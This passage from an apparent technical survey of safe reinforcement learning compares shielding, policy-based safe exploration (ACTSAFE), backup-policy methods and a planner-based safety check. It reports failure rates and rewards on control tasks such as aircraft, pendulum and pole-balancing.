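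In practice, the adaptive shield often greatly reduced failures. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 3.9% with the adaptive one. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent failed at a similar rate (4.5%) but earned more than twice the reward (19.9 compared with 8.3). In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. Without a shield, it took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield it never failed, but it took the risky road again when the shield's lookahead was 75 steps instead of 100.

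In an aircraft task, however, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes despite the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so its intervals along that route were narrow. This made the route look safer than less familiar alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the failure rate to 12.9%.

### Where the first safe data come from

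Learning a model safely requires a shield, which must itself be built from a model. Starting cautiously only partly solves this, because cautious driving produces little data about riskier driving. If the braking car never exceeds speed 1, it can record thousands of moves without learning how often it slips at speed 3. An engineer can assume that the slip probability is the same at every speed, so that data from slow drives can be used to estimate it at higher speeds. But if the tyres slip more at high speed, the shield will be too lenient where the car is in most danger, and the slow drives cannot reveal the mistake.

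One answer is to start with policies instead of states. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) needs at least one policy known to keep the expected cost within its budget. The agent explores with the safe policies from which it will learn the most about the dynamics, and adds other policies to the safe set if they are similar enough to a safe one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode uses a policy that meets the budget. The proof requires Gaussian noise and known limits on how quickly the dynamics and costs can change.

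On two small control tasks, the agent incurred no safety costs while exploring, whereas a version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur them. The agent's caution lowered its final reward on a pendulum task. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues considered safety impractical for a neural network that starts with random weights, so they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalizing unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of all the data, but on a real robot those steps would need a supervisor or a protected area.

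A backup policy lets the agent try new behaviour for part of an episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses a conservative policy as the backup, for example one trained in a simulator. At each step, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the backup. If the sum is below the budget, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. Ignoring discounting, an action with an estimated future cost of 5 passes, but one with an estimate of 7 does not.

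The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the backup takes over early where the model is poor. The agent also trains in a learned simulation, which ends whenever the backup would take over and credits the agent with a cautious estimate of the backup's return. The agent therefore has a reason to depart from the backup only when it can do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within budget throughout learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee requires the backup to meet the budget in every model that the initial knowledge allows, and the real system must be one of those models. If the gap between simulator and reality is larger than the engineer assumed, even the first episode may be unsafe.

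Galesloot and colleagues use recorded data, which require no new exploration, but someone has already taken the risk of collecting them. The data also contain little about actions that the old policy rarely took, so the intervals for those actions stay wide and the shield usually has to block them, even if they are good.

A planner can sometimes replace a list of unsafe states. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, consider tasks in which the agent can never recover from an unsafe state. Before the agent acts, their program simulates the action and searches for a way back to the previous state. If that state was safe and the agent can return to it, the new state must be safe too. The method needs an accurate, deterministic simulator, so users must still know the dynamics, but they don't have to specify the unsafe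 states.

The search only has to end near the previous state, and a nearby state may be unsafe, which weakens the argument. In a test with 300,000 random trajectories around obstacles, the check never approved an unsafe action. It wrongly rejected 264,064 safe actions with a strict tolerance and 27,974 when the tolerance was doubled. During training on a pole-balancing task, the agent had no violations and received almost as much reward as one with a perfect safety check. It also had no violations in a navigation task, but its reward was 843, compared with 959 for an unshielded agent that violated the constraints in 4.6% of episodes. The method would not work for the braking car because the car cannot reverse.
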